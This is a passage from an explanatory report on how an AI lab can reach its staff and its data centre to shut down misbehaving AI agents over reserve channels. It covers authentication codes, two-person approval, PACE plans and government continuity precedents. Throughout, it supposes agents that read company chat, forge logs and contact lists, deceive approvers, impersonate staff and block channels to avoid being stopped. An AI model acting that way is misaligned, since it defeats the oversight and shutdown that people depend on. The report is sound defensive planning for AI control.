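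A shared *code word* helps because someone who clones a voice doesn't automatically know the word. The FBI recommends that families agree on one, and colleagues can do the same. But anyone who hears the word can use it on the next call, which is a *replay attack*, and an agent may find it in a shared document. A Ferrari executive stopped a voice impostor in 2024 by asking a personal question, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*, but an agent that has read the executive's mailbox might know the answer.

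*One-time code cards* prevent replay because both parties hold the same numbered list of random codes and cross out each code after using it. A thief who photographs the list can use all the remaining codes, and the owner may never notice. An adversary can also call a cardholder, pose as the provider and ask for the next code. Criminals already do this with login codes, and the FBI reports that people posing as officials have asked for them. A cardholder should therefore give a code only after the other party has read out a code of its own.

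With *challenge and response*, the person receiving the call chooses the question. Suppose the engineer and the night desk hold identical cards with 100 squares, each containing a random four-digit number. The night desk asks for square F7, and the engineer reads out the number. An adversary that has recorded earlier calls can answer only if the same square comes up again. If they don't cross out used squares, an adversary that has overheard the numbers for 20 squares has a 20% chance of knowing the next answer. Anyone who steals the card will pass the check, and so will an adversary that asks the engineer the same question in a second call and relays the answer.

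A *hardware key* is a small device that stores a private key and uses it to sign a random challenge when its owner presses a button. When someone logs in to a website with it, the signature also covers the site's address, so an adversary can't collect a usable signature through a fake site. But a compromised laptop might display one order and send another to the key for signing, unless the key has its own screen. Someone who steals the key and knows its PIN can also use it. Hardware keys don't help on an ordinary telephone call.

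Meeting in person defeats voice cloning and face swapping, although travel takes time. People who have never met still need proof of identity, and a company badge may not be enough. If the agents administer the lab's badge system, they may be able to authorise a badge for anyone. The lab should send someone the provider's staff already know.

The real person can pass all these checks while acting under threat. A *duress signal* is an innocent-sounding phrase or alternative code that the person can use to alert the recipient. The recipient keeps talking normally, doesn't carry out the order, and gets help. The signal should be something nobody would use by accident, and it should not appear in any document that the agents can read. It doesn't help if the agents have deceived the person, who then sees no reason to use it.

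### Comparing a short code

Two people on an encrypted call can detect a swapped key by comparing a *short authentication string*, a short code that each phone computes from the keys for that call. An adversary in the middle has a separate connection to each person, using different keys, so the two codes will almost certainly differ.

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an adversary has a one-in-a-million chance of getting matching codes on each attempt. If the codes differ, the two people should treat this as a likely attack and change channels rather than try again, because each retry gives the adversary another chance.

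The odds hold only if the adversary has to choose its keys blindly. Suppose the lab's phone and the provider's phone simply sent each other their public keys. The adversary could hold back both and try out keys of its own before replying. With 1,000 candidate keys for each side, it could compare a million pairs of codes. The chance that at least one pair matches is about 63%, and a computer could do the work in seconds.

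Phones prevent this search with a *commitment*, a message that fixes a key without revealing it. The method below simplifies ZRTP, a system for encrypted internet calls described in *RFC 6189* (Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas, 2011).

1. The lab's phone sends a hash, or fingerprint, of its public key.
2. The provider's phone sends its public key.
3. The lab's phone sends its public key, and the provider's phone checks that it matches the hash.
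4. Both phones compute the code and display it.

An attacker in the middle must send the provider a hash of its own key before it sees the provider's key, and must send the lab a substitute for the provider's key before the lab's phone reveals its key. By the time the attacker knows both genuine keys, it can no longer change its own. One side's commitment is enough because the lab's phone doesn't reveal its key until it has received one from the other side. Zimmermann and colleagues note that even a 16-bit code then leaves an attacker only one chance in 65,536.

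The code also has to reach the other person unaltered. Vaudenay described the general method in 2005 in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings*. He assumed an extra channel on which an adversary could delay, block or replay the short string, but not forge or change it. ZRTP uses the voices on the call as that channel. This was reasonable in 2011, but an adversary in the middle can now imitate each person's voice reading the code the other expects to hear. In an IBM demonstration, software replaced selected words, such as a bank account number, in a live conversation between two real people (Biometric Update's *Audio cloning can take over a phone call in real time*).

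People should compare codes face to face, before an emergency. ZRTP phones keep secret material from each call and use it in the next, so they can warn their owners if someone starts intercepting later calls. Messaging apps with long-term keys can give a similar warning when a contact's key changes. Matching codes don't protect a call from an agent that controls one of the phones. Faulty software can also undermine the check. *Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* (2017) describes a flaw in ZRTP apps that allowed wiretapping even when people compared the codes correctly.

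### Identity and authority

After the provider confirms that the caller is the engineer, it has to decide whether to obey. The engineer may have no authority to order a shutdown, or may have it only for some machines. The security chief may have full authority but be relying on a log that the agents falsified. An agent that can alter records might find it easier to deceive the real security chief than to impersonate one.

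*Two-person approval* means an order takes effect only if two authorised people approve it. It protects against one stolen card, one frightened employee or one bad decision. The recipient should contact the two people separately so that their approvals are independent. The second person should also look at the evidence, preferably from another source.

The US military combines two-person control with *sealed authenticators* for nuclear orders. The president carries a card of codes for proving identity to military commanders. The order sent to a missile crew contains a code, which two officers compare with one from a sealed packet kept in a locked safe. A broken seal would mean that someone might already have seen the code. Both officers must agree that the order is authentic, and neither can launch the missiles alone.

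These checks show only that the order is genuine. The president can decide to use nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval, and the missile crew is not responsible for judging whether the decision is wise. An AI lab can require two people to make a decision as well as to carry it out.

### An order to cut power, from call to execution

Suppose the lab rents a hall in a data centre and wants to cut the power to its machines there. The two organisations have already named four people at the lab, any two of whom can give this order. Each of the four keeps a sealed envelope at home, and the data centre has a matching envelope for each person in its safe. Both envelopes in a pair contain the same two random six-digit numbers, one for the data centre to read out and one for the lab's reply. The numbers are valid only for the order "cut power to hall 3".

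The times below are invented.

1. At 01:10 the lab's security chief calls the data centre and says, "Cut power to hall 3." The duty manager writes this down, promises nothing and hangs up.
2. At 01:12 the manager calls the security chief back on a number from a paper list. If the first caller was a stranger with a cloned voice, the real security chief will now deny having called.
3. At 01:14 the manager and a colleague check the seal on the chief's matching envelope and open it. The manager reads out the first number, which shows the security chief that the data centre is on the line. The chief checks it and replies with the second.
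4. At 01:18 the manager calls the lab's head of operations, who has examined the evidence separately. The manager asks what the lab wants done, without repeating the order. The head of operations gives the same order, and they exchange the numbers from the second pair of envelopes.
5. At 01:23 the manager checks a paper list of everything that depends on hall 3. The list shows only the lab's machines.
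6. At 01:25 two employees open the circuit breakers for those machines by hand. They don't rely on the power-control software, which the agents might be able to reach. They also don't just disconnect the building from the grid, because the batteries and generators would take over.
7. At 01:30 the employees confirm that the machines are off, and the manager tells both approvers.

If somebody on the line changed "hall 3" to "hall 8", the manager would open the envelope for hall 8 and read out a number that the security chief didn't recognise. Somebody who stole the pair of numbers for cutting the power couldn't use them to restore it, because the order to restore power has its own envelopes.

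Suppose somebody with the security chief's voice calls at 01:24 to cancel the power cut. The manager treats the cancellation as a new order and asks for the numbers that belong to it. If the caller can't give them, the power cut goes ahead. The lab would lose some work if the chief really wanted to cancel but couldn't find the right envelope, whereas accepting a forged cancellation would leave the agents running.

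Agents that deceive both approvers can still obtain a genuine order under this procedure, and an adversary that blocks the telephones can prevent one. A thief would need two envelopes and some way to receive both call-backs, which is much harder than cloning a voice.

### What strict checks cost

Even when everybody answers at once, this order takes 20 minutes, and the agents keep running during that time. That delay may be acceptable for a power cut, which can damage work and affect other people, but it is too long for a short, easily reversed pause. One call-back might be enough for a pause like that.

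Two-person approval often fails because somebody is asleep. If each approver answers the telephone at night 70% of the time, independently of the other, the data centre will reach two named people only 49% of the time. If any two of four people will do, it will reach two of them about 92% of the time. The extra envelopes give a thief more opportunities, but the effect may be small. If a thief has a 2% chance of getting each envelope, the chance of getting two rises from 0.04% with two envelopes to about 0.23% with four.

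Each additional check can also reject the right person. In the trial by Firc and colleagues, the complete system let through 2.8% of the face-swap sessions but rejected 11.1% of the genuine ones. If three checks each reject 5% of genuine callers and their errors are independent, together they will reject about 14%. The figure could be higher during an emergency, when people misread codes, forget PINs or call from a borrowed phone.

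Organisations therefore need another way to verify somebody who fails a check, and impostors will try to exploit it. Google Cloud reports that attackers have cloned executives' voices and made high-pressure calls to help desks to obtain the executives' login credentials. If the data centre accepted a plausible story about a lost envelope, an impostor could get through without the numbers. The data centre would do better to ask for another of the four approvers, or to have the security chief come to the gate, where somebody who knows the chief can confirm who it is.

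## Which reserve channels should an organisation keep?

When its telephones don't work, the data centre can't check the order to cut power unless the security chief has another way to reach the duty manager, and both must already know what it is. A PACE plan, the ordered list of channels, specifies this in advance.

### The four levels

CISA's *Set Your PACE* (2025) defines the primary channel as the best and intended one, and the alternate as a common but less suitable one. The contingency channel may be slow or inconvenient but can do the job, and the emergency channel is the last resort. PNNL, a US national laboratory, suggests satellite phones and radios for the contingency level, and runners or pen and paper for the emergency one.

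Each fallback channel usually carries less information than the one before it. People can email a document, but over the telephone they can only describe it. The last fallback may be a written note carried across town. Asking "Which server did you mean?" takes seconds in a chat and perhaps an hour by courier, so CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023) recommends forms that make the sender include everything the first time. A lab's form could have fields for which machines to stop, when to stop them, who approved the order and how to confirm that it worked.

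CISA also warns against listing email, Facebook and text messages as three levels if they all reach people through the same phone and mobile data connection.

CISA wrote this advice mainly for public safety organisations dealing with equipment failure, so its plans move to the next level when the current channel stops working. An agent that quietly reads the company chat leaves it working, so a lab also has to switch channels when it suspects that one is compromised. *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (Sledjeski and Bristow, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation MITRE, covers a situation closer to the lab's. It advises organisations to plan how they would shift quietly to an out-of-band channel if an intruder might be on the network.

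### Comparing the options

The ratings below are judgements about how well each channel resists reading, forging and blocking. They assume that the adversary controls the lab's systems and may have compromised a supplier's, but has no people on site. "Clean" devices have never held a company account, and the company's device-management software doesn't control them.

| Channel | Depends on | Speed and capacity | Reading | Forging | Blocking |
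|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chat service on clean devices | Internet access, the chat supplier, the devices | Seconds; dozens of people, with files | Strong | Strong once members have compared keys | Weak |
| Mobile calls on another carrier | The carrier, electricity, links to other carriers | Minutes; a few people per call | Weak if the intruder is in the carrier | Weak without a code | Moderate |
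| Satellite phones | Satellites, ground stations, batteries, open sky | Minutes; a few people per call | Moderate | Weak without a code | Moderate |
| Two-way radio | Radio sets, batteries, trained users, sometimes relay stations | Seconds; everyone in range, one speaker at a time | Weak unless encrypted | Weak without a code | Strong, except against jamming |
| Couriers | People, transport, known addresses | Minutes to hours; one site per trip | Strong | Strong if the recipient knows the courier | Strong |
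| Fixed meeting place | People who can travel there | Travel time, then immediate; a roomful | Strong if nobody brings a device | Strong | Strong |

Satellite phones depend on ground infrastructure. Their traffic passes through ground stations and then mostly over ordinary networks, and satellite operators increasingly rely on cloud services. If the ordinary networks fail over a wide area, many other users will also switch to satellites and may overload them. Sledjeski and Bristow therefore accept satellites as a contingency channel but advise against relying on them as the emergency channel.

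Radio can work without any supplier, but it carries little data. Sledjeski and Bristow put the range of high-frequency radio at more than 3,000 miles and its speed at 3 to 240 kilobits per second. At the lowest speed, a page of text takes about five seconds to send and a gigabyte of logs takes about a month. A courier with a storage drive would be much faster for the logs. One infrastructure operator told Sledjeski and Bristow that it would "use runners". They consider this feasible in a small area with trained people but difficult to sustain over a large one.

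For a lab with one main site, the most useful combination is probably a separate chat service, basic phones on another carrier and a fixed meeting place. The chat can carry evidence, the phones can wake people, and the meeting place still works if both fail. Satellite phones and radios make more sense for a grid company with distant sites, or for a lab whose data centre is several hours away.

### Why independence matters more than number

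Suppose a lab has three reserve channels, and each fails 5% of the time when someone needs it. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared login service, which takes down all three at once. The lab then loses every channel about once in 200 occasions. Adding a fourth channel that uses the same login barely changes this rate. Moving one of the original three to a separate login, without making that channel more reliable, reduces the rate to about once in 2,800.

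These figures are a best case because they assume random failures, whereas an adversary can find the shared login, attack it first, and time the attack for when people need the channels. The calculation also counts a channel as working if messages get through, even if agents are reading or forging them.

Accidents show how easily organisations overlook a shared dependence. On 4 October 2021 Facebook's engineers ran a maintenance command to check capacity on the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected all of the data centres, and a bug kept a checking tool from stopping it. The servers that translate Facebook's web addresses into numerical ones then became unreachable, which broke many of the tools the engineers would have used to find the fault. According to Facebook (2021), its normal and out-of-band access to the network were both down. The company doesn't explain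 why the out-of-band access failed, but it evidently wasn't independent of the systems that had gone down.

Facebook's October 2021 outage lasted from late morning until evening, US Eastern time, according to Communications of the ACM. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that staff lost company email and internal messaging, and that their door badges stopped working. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down. A lab should therefore choose a meeting place that people can enter without a company badge.

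The Canadian telecommunications company Rogers lost its own staff's phones on 8 July 2022. Its mobile and fixed-line services ran through the same core network, which crashed after staff removed a filter from some routers. More than 12 million customers lost service, and restoring it took until the next morning. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, describes how the failure hampered the response:

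- Most staff relied on Rogers for their mobile and internet connections, so the company had trouble assembling its incident team.
- The network for repairing equipment remotely depended on the core that had failed, so technicians had to travel to the routers.
- Close to five hours after the outage began, Rogers sent its remote sites SIM cards from rival carriers so that staff there could communicate.
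- Rogers took four hours to notify the companies that run the 911 emergency network, and said its operations centre had no connection until then.
- Staff couldn't see the error logs at first and needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

Rogers' chief technology officer reached counterparts at two rival carriers a little over an hour after the failure and warned them of possible cyberattacks. There had been no attack, but nobody could rule one out yet. Rogers has since given its incident and crisis teams backup connections from other companies. In a July 2026 letter listed in the CRTC's *General Information*, the regulator's file on the outage, Rogers confirmed that it had carried out all the measures Xona Partners recommended.

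Buying phones from a second carrier may not be enough. Sledjeski and Bristow point out that one carrier's lines may run through another's equipment. Carriers may also depend on the same electricity and roads. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, 74% of mobile sites in western North Carolina were down. The state's backup radio network had trouble too, partly because debris kept crews from refuelling all the generators at its towers.

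### The outages of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, a failure at Microsoft disrupted its email service, Outlook, and its chat and video service, Teams. A company with Teams as its primary channel and Outlook as its alternate could have lost both at once.

Two days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours. A technician had installed a router at a remote site in Arkansas despite trouble configuring it. The router set off a flood of messages that spread through a backup copper line and overwhelmed the FAA's network, the agency's head testified (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). The problem affected both primary and backup lines, and radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

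Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the contractor blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Hanson also reports that the FAA found no indication of a cyberattack. Under either explanation, equipment at one site could disrupt main and backup lines across the country.

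Problems followed at United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the NSA by the 17th. The NSA lost an internal network for classified messages during what it called routine maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. In a separate incident that month, somebody broke into an unclassified CIA system.

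An ordinary outage could therefore coincide with a control incident. Responders who lose a channel shouldn't take that as proof that an agent blocked it, but they should switch to the reserve because they need a working channel whatever the cause.

### A PACE plan for the lab

The plan below would suit the lab in the Friday case. The numbers of people and minutes are illustrative.

| Level | Channel | Who is on it | When to move on | How people learn of the move |
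|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Company chat, email and video calls | All staff | Somebody suspects that agents can access any of them | An alert sounds on the reserve chat; nobody mentions it on company systems |
| Alternate | Separate chat service on clean devices that use the first carrier | 25 people: security staff, executives, engineers who can stop machines, and the cloud provider's night desk | Fewer than half reply within 10 minutes, or an unknown member appears | The person leading the response telephones them |
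| Contingency | Calls between basic phones on a second carrier | The 10 people who can order or carry out a shutdown, including the night desk | 20 minutes of calls fail to reach enough people to approve a shutdown, or a caller fails an identity check | An agreed phrase by telephone, or 30 minutes without a valid check-in |
| Emergency | A meeting place near the lab, with a courier to the cloud provider | The same 10 people, with the night desk reached by courier | No channel remains, so standing orders apply | Everyone's printed card gives the place and the rule for going there |

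Under this plan, the engineer sends an alert on the reserve chat without waiting to confirm a suspicion, and everyone on duty has a charged device that will sound at night.

People also have to know when to move if no message can reach them. Sledjeski and Bristow recommend rules based on time, such as sending someone to the control centre if it has been silent for a set number of hours. In the lab's plan, the leader checks in every 15 minutes after the first alert, and anyone who doesn't receive two check-ins in a row goes to the meeting place. Each check-in includes the next code from a printed card, so an agent can't keep people waiting by forging check-ins.

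This rule doesn't help if the first alert never arrives, because nobody will have started counting. The engineer then has to try each channel in turn and, if necessary, drive to an executive's home, so the printed list should include home addresses.

An adversary may also block a secure channel to push people onto one it can read. So if the chat goes silent, responders shouldn't read out the shutdown plan over ordinary phone calls. They can use the phones to summon people with codebook phrases, which Sledjeski and Bristow recommend for some messages. "The dentist has moved your appointment to two" could mean "Be at the meeting place by 02:00". Responders should also skip any level that depends on something they already suspect. For example, if the agents might control the second carrier, the team should go straight from the chat to the meeting place.

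At three minutes a call, one person needs 72 minutes to phone 24 others. If that person calls four people and each of them calls five more, all 24 get the news within 27 minutes. The four should report back when they finish, because one unanswered call could otherwise leave five more people uninformed.

### Details that defeat a reserve channel

The login is the easiest shared dependence to miss. A reserve chat with its own passwords is still in-band if the service sends password resets to company email. Fried and Toledo advise that the second sign-in step, such as approving a prompt on a phone, shouldn't depend on the company's login provider either. They also recommend a service with encrypted calls, chat, file sharing and a way to alert the whole team at once. If the reserve lacks file sharing, for example, people may go back to the company's systems to send a file.

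Contact lists are often online, where an outage can make them unavailable. At a 2024 exercise that MITRE ran for US agencies and infrastructure operators, many emergency managers and utilities weren't sure that their printed lists were complete or current, and some no longer kept any. PNNL recommends printing the list regularly and writing the date of the last update beside each contact. The organisation should also have somebody call every new number before printing it, since a list taken from the staff directory could contain numbers that AI agents have changed.

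If an executive joins a reserve call from a work laptop, the laptop's AI note-taker may join too. Everyone on the call, including the cloud provider's staff, should use a reserve device and turn off any built-in transcription or assistant. The leader should start by reading out the participant list and asking about any name that nobody recognises.

A phone that has spent a year in a drawer may have a flat battery, an expired SIM card or a chat app too old to connect. It will also lack fixes for security flaws discovered during that year. But a faulty update can make all the reserve devices fail at once. In 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. An organisation could update half of its reserve devices, make a test call on each, and update the rest a few days later.

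### Legal requirements and commercial products

The European Union already requires some organisations to consider emergency channels. NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and larger organisations of the types it lists, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*. The security measures they must take include "secured emergency communication systems within the entity, where appropriate" (Article 21(2)(j), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 — Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*).

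The requirement applies only "where appropriate", so organisations can decide that they don't need such a system. "Secured" doesn't necessarily mean independent of the company login, and "within the entity" leaves out communication between a lab and its cloud provider. An organisation could plausibly comply and still be unable to reach the people who can switch off its machines.

Some companies sell reserve channels designed for AI incidents. In June 2026 CYGNVS launched an online control room where executives, lawyers, security staff and outside advisers can manage such an incident. It runs on infrastructure separate from the customer's and includes response plans, exercises and reporting templates. Patti Degnan of the investment firm a16z supported the launch, arguing that an AI with access to the response plans or messages "could obfuscate, evade, or manipulate" (quoted in BriefGlance's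 *When AI Goes Rogue*, 2026).

CYGNVS has a commercial interest in this argument, and the article largely repeats the company's case. According to CYGNVS, more than 3,000 organisations use its platform, and customers run over 50 major incidents on it each week. Those figures show demand, but not whether the control room would keep out a capable AI agent. The argument for separation is still sound, because agents did get into Hugging Face's chat in July.

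A hosted control room also makes a lab depend on its supplier. Before buying one, the lab should ask which cloud it runs in, how users log in and recover their accounts, and whether any AI tool can read what they write there. The lab should also keep its phones and its meeting place, since an outage at the supplier could make the control room unavailable during an emergency.

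## What can be learned from continuity-of-government communications?

Governments have kept reserve channels since the Cold War, and the United States publishes much of its guidance for its own. *Continuity of government* means keeping lawful authority and essential services going when an attack or disaster kills leaders, destroys offices or cuts communications. Continuity plans specify who replaces a missing official, where that person works and how they reach everyone else. An AI lab that can't reach its executives on a Friday night must answer the same questions. But government planners prepared mainly for bombs, storms and overloaded telephone lines, so a lab can copy some of their arrangements but should avoid others.

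### From the Cuban missile crisis to the present rules

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had no direct line. After the United States accepted a Soviet offer to withdraw the missiles, it waited almost 12 hours for a reply while its forces stood ready to attack Cuba. The National Communications System's *Forty Years of Service to the Nation* (2004), an anniversary booklet, attributes the wait to delays in sending and receiving the American message. The agency was created because of the crisis, so it may have dramatised the story.

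President Kennedy founded the National Communications System (NCS) on 21 August 1963 to link the networks of six agencies, including the Defense Department, the State Department and the CIA. The founding plan, *Establishment of the National Communications System*, mainly covered long-distance lines between fixed points. Planners first wanted a single unified system, but in 1972 they decided that separate networks able to work together would serve the government better, and the NCS became a confederation.

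For decades AT&T ran most of the telephones in the United States, so the government had a single partner in an emergency. After AT&T's breakup, President Reagan signed an order in 1984 that made the National Communications System (NCS) the center for joint planning between the government and the many new telephone companies. President Obama replaced that order with Executive Order 13618 in 2012 and closed the NCS. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now runs the main NCS services.

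The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) writes the detailed continuity rules for federal agencies. According to FEMA (2020), its continuity office includes the Mount Weather Emergency Operations Center, a protected site in Virginia. The table lists the main documents and their likely status in 2026.

| Document | What it does | Likely status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13618 (2012) | Gives agencies their duties in emergency communications | In force |
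| Presidential Policy Directive 40 (2016) | Sets national continuity policy | Superseded by the 2025 memorandum |
| Executive Order 13961 (2020) | Organises federal continuity work | Three of its eight sections remain |
| FEMA's continuity directive (August 2024) | Sets detailed requirements for federal agencies | In force, although it cites the 2016 policy |
| National Security Memorandum 32 (January 2025) | Sets a newer national continuity policy | In force |

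The third column is an inference because part of the record is secret. In January 2025 the White House revoked the other five sections of the 2020 order and pointed to the new memorandum. Two months later, under a new president, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) required the national security adviser to review all continuity policies and recommend which to revise or replace. The law firm Wiley's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* gives the deadline as 15 September 2025.

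A presidential directive stays in force under later presidents unless it sets an end date or another directive supersedes it, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) by EPIC, a US privacy group. EPIC lists eight national security memoranda from the president's second term up to October 2025. None of the seven public ones concerns continuity, but the eighth is unpublished. The list may also have gaps, since EPIC counts only 25 memoranda from the previous administration, which issued one numbered 32. The older continuity rules therefore probably still apply, but a secret directive could have replaced them.

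### Priority calls, priority repairs and shared radio

When too many people telephone at once, most calls fail. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) moves a subscriber's call ahead of the others on landline networks. The subscriber dials an access number, then enters a PIN and the number they want. According to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS)*, 98% of these calls get through, and they don't cut off calls already in progress. The idea grew out of a 1980s programme for telephoning during a nuclear war. The Wireless Priority Service (WPS) does the same for mobile calls, which the subscriber makes by dialling a short prefix before the number.

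The network uses the PIN to check that the caller has a subscription, but the person who answers can't use it to verify who is calling. An impostor with a stolen card would get the same priority as the real security chief.

Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) covers the lines themselves. If a flood cuts the cables to a hospital and a shopping centre, the carrier must repair the hospital's enrolled line first. It also speeds up the installation of new lines. TSP won't help if the line is intact but an agent has disabled the equipment at either end.

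SHARES (Shared Resources) is a voluntary network of high-frequency radio stations that works without telephone lines. The stations belong to government bodies, companies and disaster-relief organisations. In 2004 there were more than 1,100, including some in every US state. High-frequency signals reflect off the upper atmosphere, so they can cross a continent without cables or satellites. Operators pass messages from station to station and, according to CISA's *Accessing SHARES*, nobody has to activate the network first. The sender only has to use the flag word "SHARES". Because that word is public, it doesn't prove who sent the message.

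FEMA runs separate systems for warnings. An authorised official writes one alert in the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which sends it to mobile phones, broadcasters and weather radios. FEMA has also given dozens of radio stations generators and fuel so they can keep broadcasting. A dedicated telephone network connects federal, state and local warning centres, and a high-frequency radio network connects FEMA with the states.

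IPAWS checks a digital signature on each alert, which offers some protection against forgery, but it can't check whether the alert is true. On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. An AI agent controlling an authorised official's computer might be able to send a false alert that passes the signature check.

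| Service | Availability | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GETS and WPS | Protects against congestion | None added | None added |
| TSP | Shortens outages | None added | None added |
| SHARES | Works when ordinary networks fail | Weak, because anyone in range can listen | Weak without a separate code |
| IPAWS | Reaches the public by several routes | Not needed for public warnings | Signatures show which agency's account sent an alert |
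| FEMA's warning line and radio network | Give officials a route outside the public network | Limited | Limited, unless users check who is speaking |

Almost all of these measures protect availability. If hackers are inside a telephone company, as Salt Typhoon was, they can listen to a priority call as easily as any other, and the priority marking might help them find the important calls. Officials who follow CISA's advice and use an encrypted app instead may lose their priority, because GETS and WPS were made for ordinary telephone calls. When the network is congested, they might have to give up privacy to get a call through.

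Under Britain's Mobile Telecommunication Privileged Access Scheme, introduced in 2009, the police commander at a major incident notifies the mobile networks and asks them to watch for congestion. If calls start failing, the networks can give priority to phones with special SIM cards, which only emergency responders and the organisations that support them can get. Users don't need a PIN or a prefix. American subscribers can use GETS without anyone switching it on, but the British scheme depends on the commander's message reaching the networks. An adversary could block or forge that message.

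### Design rules that a lab can copy

The US military can send orders to its nuclear forces by several routes, each with a different weakness. The orders can travel by landline, satellite and several kinds of radio, and Navy aircraft can also transmit them from a trailing wire several kilometres long. Cutting cables doesn't affect the aircraft, and destroying satellites doesn't stop very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water. Similarly, a lab with three chat apps would gain more from adding a courier than a fourth app, because a courier has different weaknesses from the apps.

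Very-low-frequency radio carries so little data that orders have to be short. Each message refers to a plan that the crew already holds, and the crew checks the message against sealed authenticators. At 50 bits per second, a 30-character order takes about five seconds to send, while a one-megabyte file would take almost two days. A lab could also number its shutdown plans, so that "plan 4" means "halt all agents and revoke their keys". People can read such an order aloud over a bad line or encrypt it by hand. The sender and recipient must hold the same list. They should keep it on paper, because if an agent edits the cloud provider's copy, a genuine order for plan 4 will produce the wrong action.

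Simple equipment has fewer weaknesses for an adversary to attack, and tired people make fewer mistakes with it. The first link between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters, which could only send and print text. The lab's nearest equivalent is a basic phone that can't install apps. CISA offers an app that dials GETS and WPS calls and, according to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service*, reduces dialling errors. Staff with basic phones can't use the app, so they should practise dialling by hand.

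An alternate site is most useful if people are already there. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) distinguishes hot sites, which run around the clock, from warm sites, which need up to 12 hours to become operational, and cold sites, which have no daily staff. FEMA also requires agencies to name a group in another region that can take over their essential work within 12 hours and continue it for at least 30 days. A lab with an office eight time zones away could give a few people there the authority and means to stop AI agents. They would be awake when headquarters staff are asleep, and nobody would have to travel.

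For each leadership post, FEMA requires an agency to list at least three positions whose holders can take over. Because the list uses positions instead of names, it stays valid when somebody leaves. Where possible, at least one successor to a key post should work far from the others. A separate document states what each successor may decide, and when that authority begins and ends. With such a list, the engineer in the Friday case would know whom to call after the first executive didn't answer.

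Reserve equipment can fail without anyone noticing, so the time between tests matters. FEMA requires agencies to test their contact lists every month, their main and reserve communications every quarter, and the backup power at alternate sites every year. If a reserve phone develops a fault once every two years on average, and staff repair it as soon as a test reveals the fault, the phone will be broken about 2% of the time with monthly tests, 6% with quarterly tests and 21% with yearly tests. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline exchange test messages every hour.

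### Links between governments that distrust each other

The US–Soviet hotline is the closest precedent for a channel between organisations that don't trust each other. The two countries agreed to it in June 1963, and DISA, the US military's communications agency, dates the first working cable circuit to 30 August of that year. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The two countries later added satellites. Leaders used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, among other crises.

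The Washington–Moscow hotline has always carried text rather than speech. Text gives translators time to work and leaders time to think before they answer, and it leaves a record. A cloned voice would also be of no use to an impostor. The two sides encrypted their messages with one-time tapes, a machine version of the one-time pad, and each country's embassy delivered its tapes by hand. Neither side had to reveal its secret encryption methods or trust the other's.

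The hotline shows each government that a message comes from the other's terminal, but not that the message is honest, and neither side ever expected it to. Similarly, two AI labs with a direct line could each be sure where a warning came from but would still need evidence that it was true.

The Institute for Security and Technology wants to connect all nuclear-armed states in this way. In 2019 it proposed CATALINK, which would supplement existing hotlines. The institute's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes three parts. Leaders would write messages on the Puck, a simple and secure device. The Broker would connect the Puck to ROCCS, a permanently active *mesh network* in which each device, or node, passes on messages for the others. If one node fails, messages take another path.

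Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), an early study of the idea, calls for "radical simplicity" from the hardware up, with as few components as possible. This simplicity helps against an adversary inside the software, because engineers can inspect a simple device more thoroughly than a smartphone. The network around the device would be much harder to keep simple. It would span the world and need common technical standards, and participants in a 2024 workshop also suggested adding satellites (Steins 2025, *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*).

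A mesh also protects better against broken nodes than against compromised ones. If ten nodes run the same software and an agent finds a flaw in it, the agent may be able to take over all ten. Even if the Pucks encrypted everything, the agent could still drop messages.

CATALINK is still a blueprint, so nobody yet knows how well it would work. The Institute for Security and Technology has Swiss and German support for the project through 2027. Steins reports a recommendation to involve Russian and Chinese technical experts in the design, since a government is unlikely to rely on a device that only its rivals have inspected.

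In February 2026, the institute held an exercise in Geneva in which diplomats, policy experts and technologists played the leaders of four fictional nuclear powers. The scenario began with damage to undersea cables, which cut internet and secure military links, and further failures followed. As communications got worse, the players found it harder to tell deception from an accidental fault. Some tried social media and public speeches, which others had little reason to believe. Intermediaries could help confirm that a message was genuine, but using them might take too long.

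These findings are preliminary and come from one game, whose organiser promotes a product that would address the problems found. They still match the engineer's difficulty in telling whether an executive is asleep or the call has been blocked.

At the same event, David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, said that hotlines depend heavily on trust and on authority that leaders have delegated in advance. Even a robust line fails if the person at the other end hesitates to answer. Neither CATALINK's hardware nor a lab's reserve phones would solve that problem.

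### Where the model does not fit

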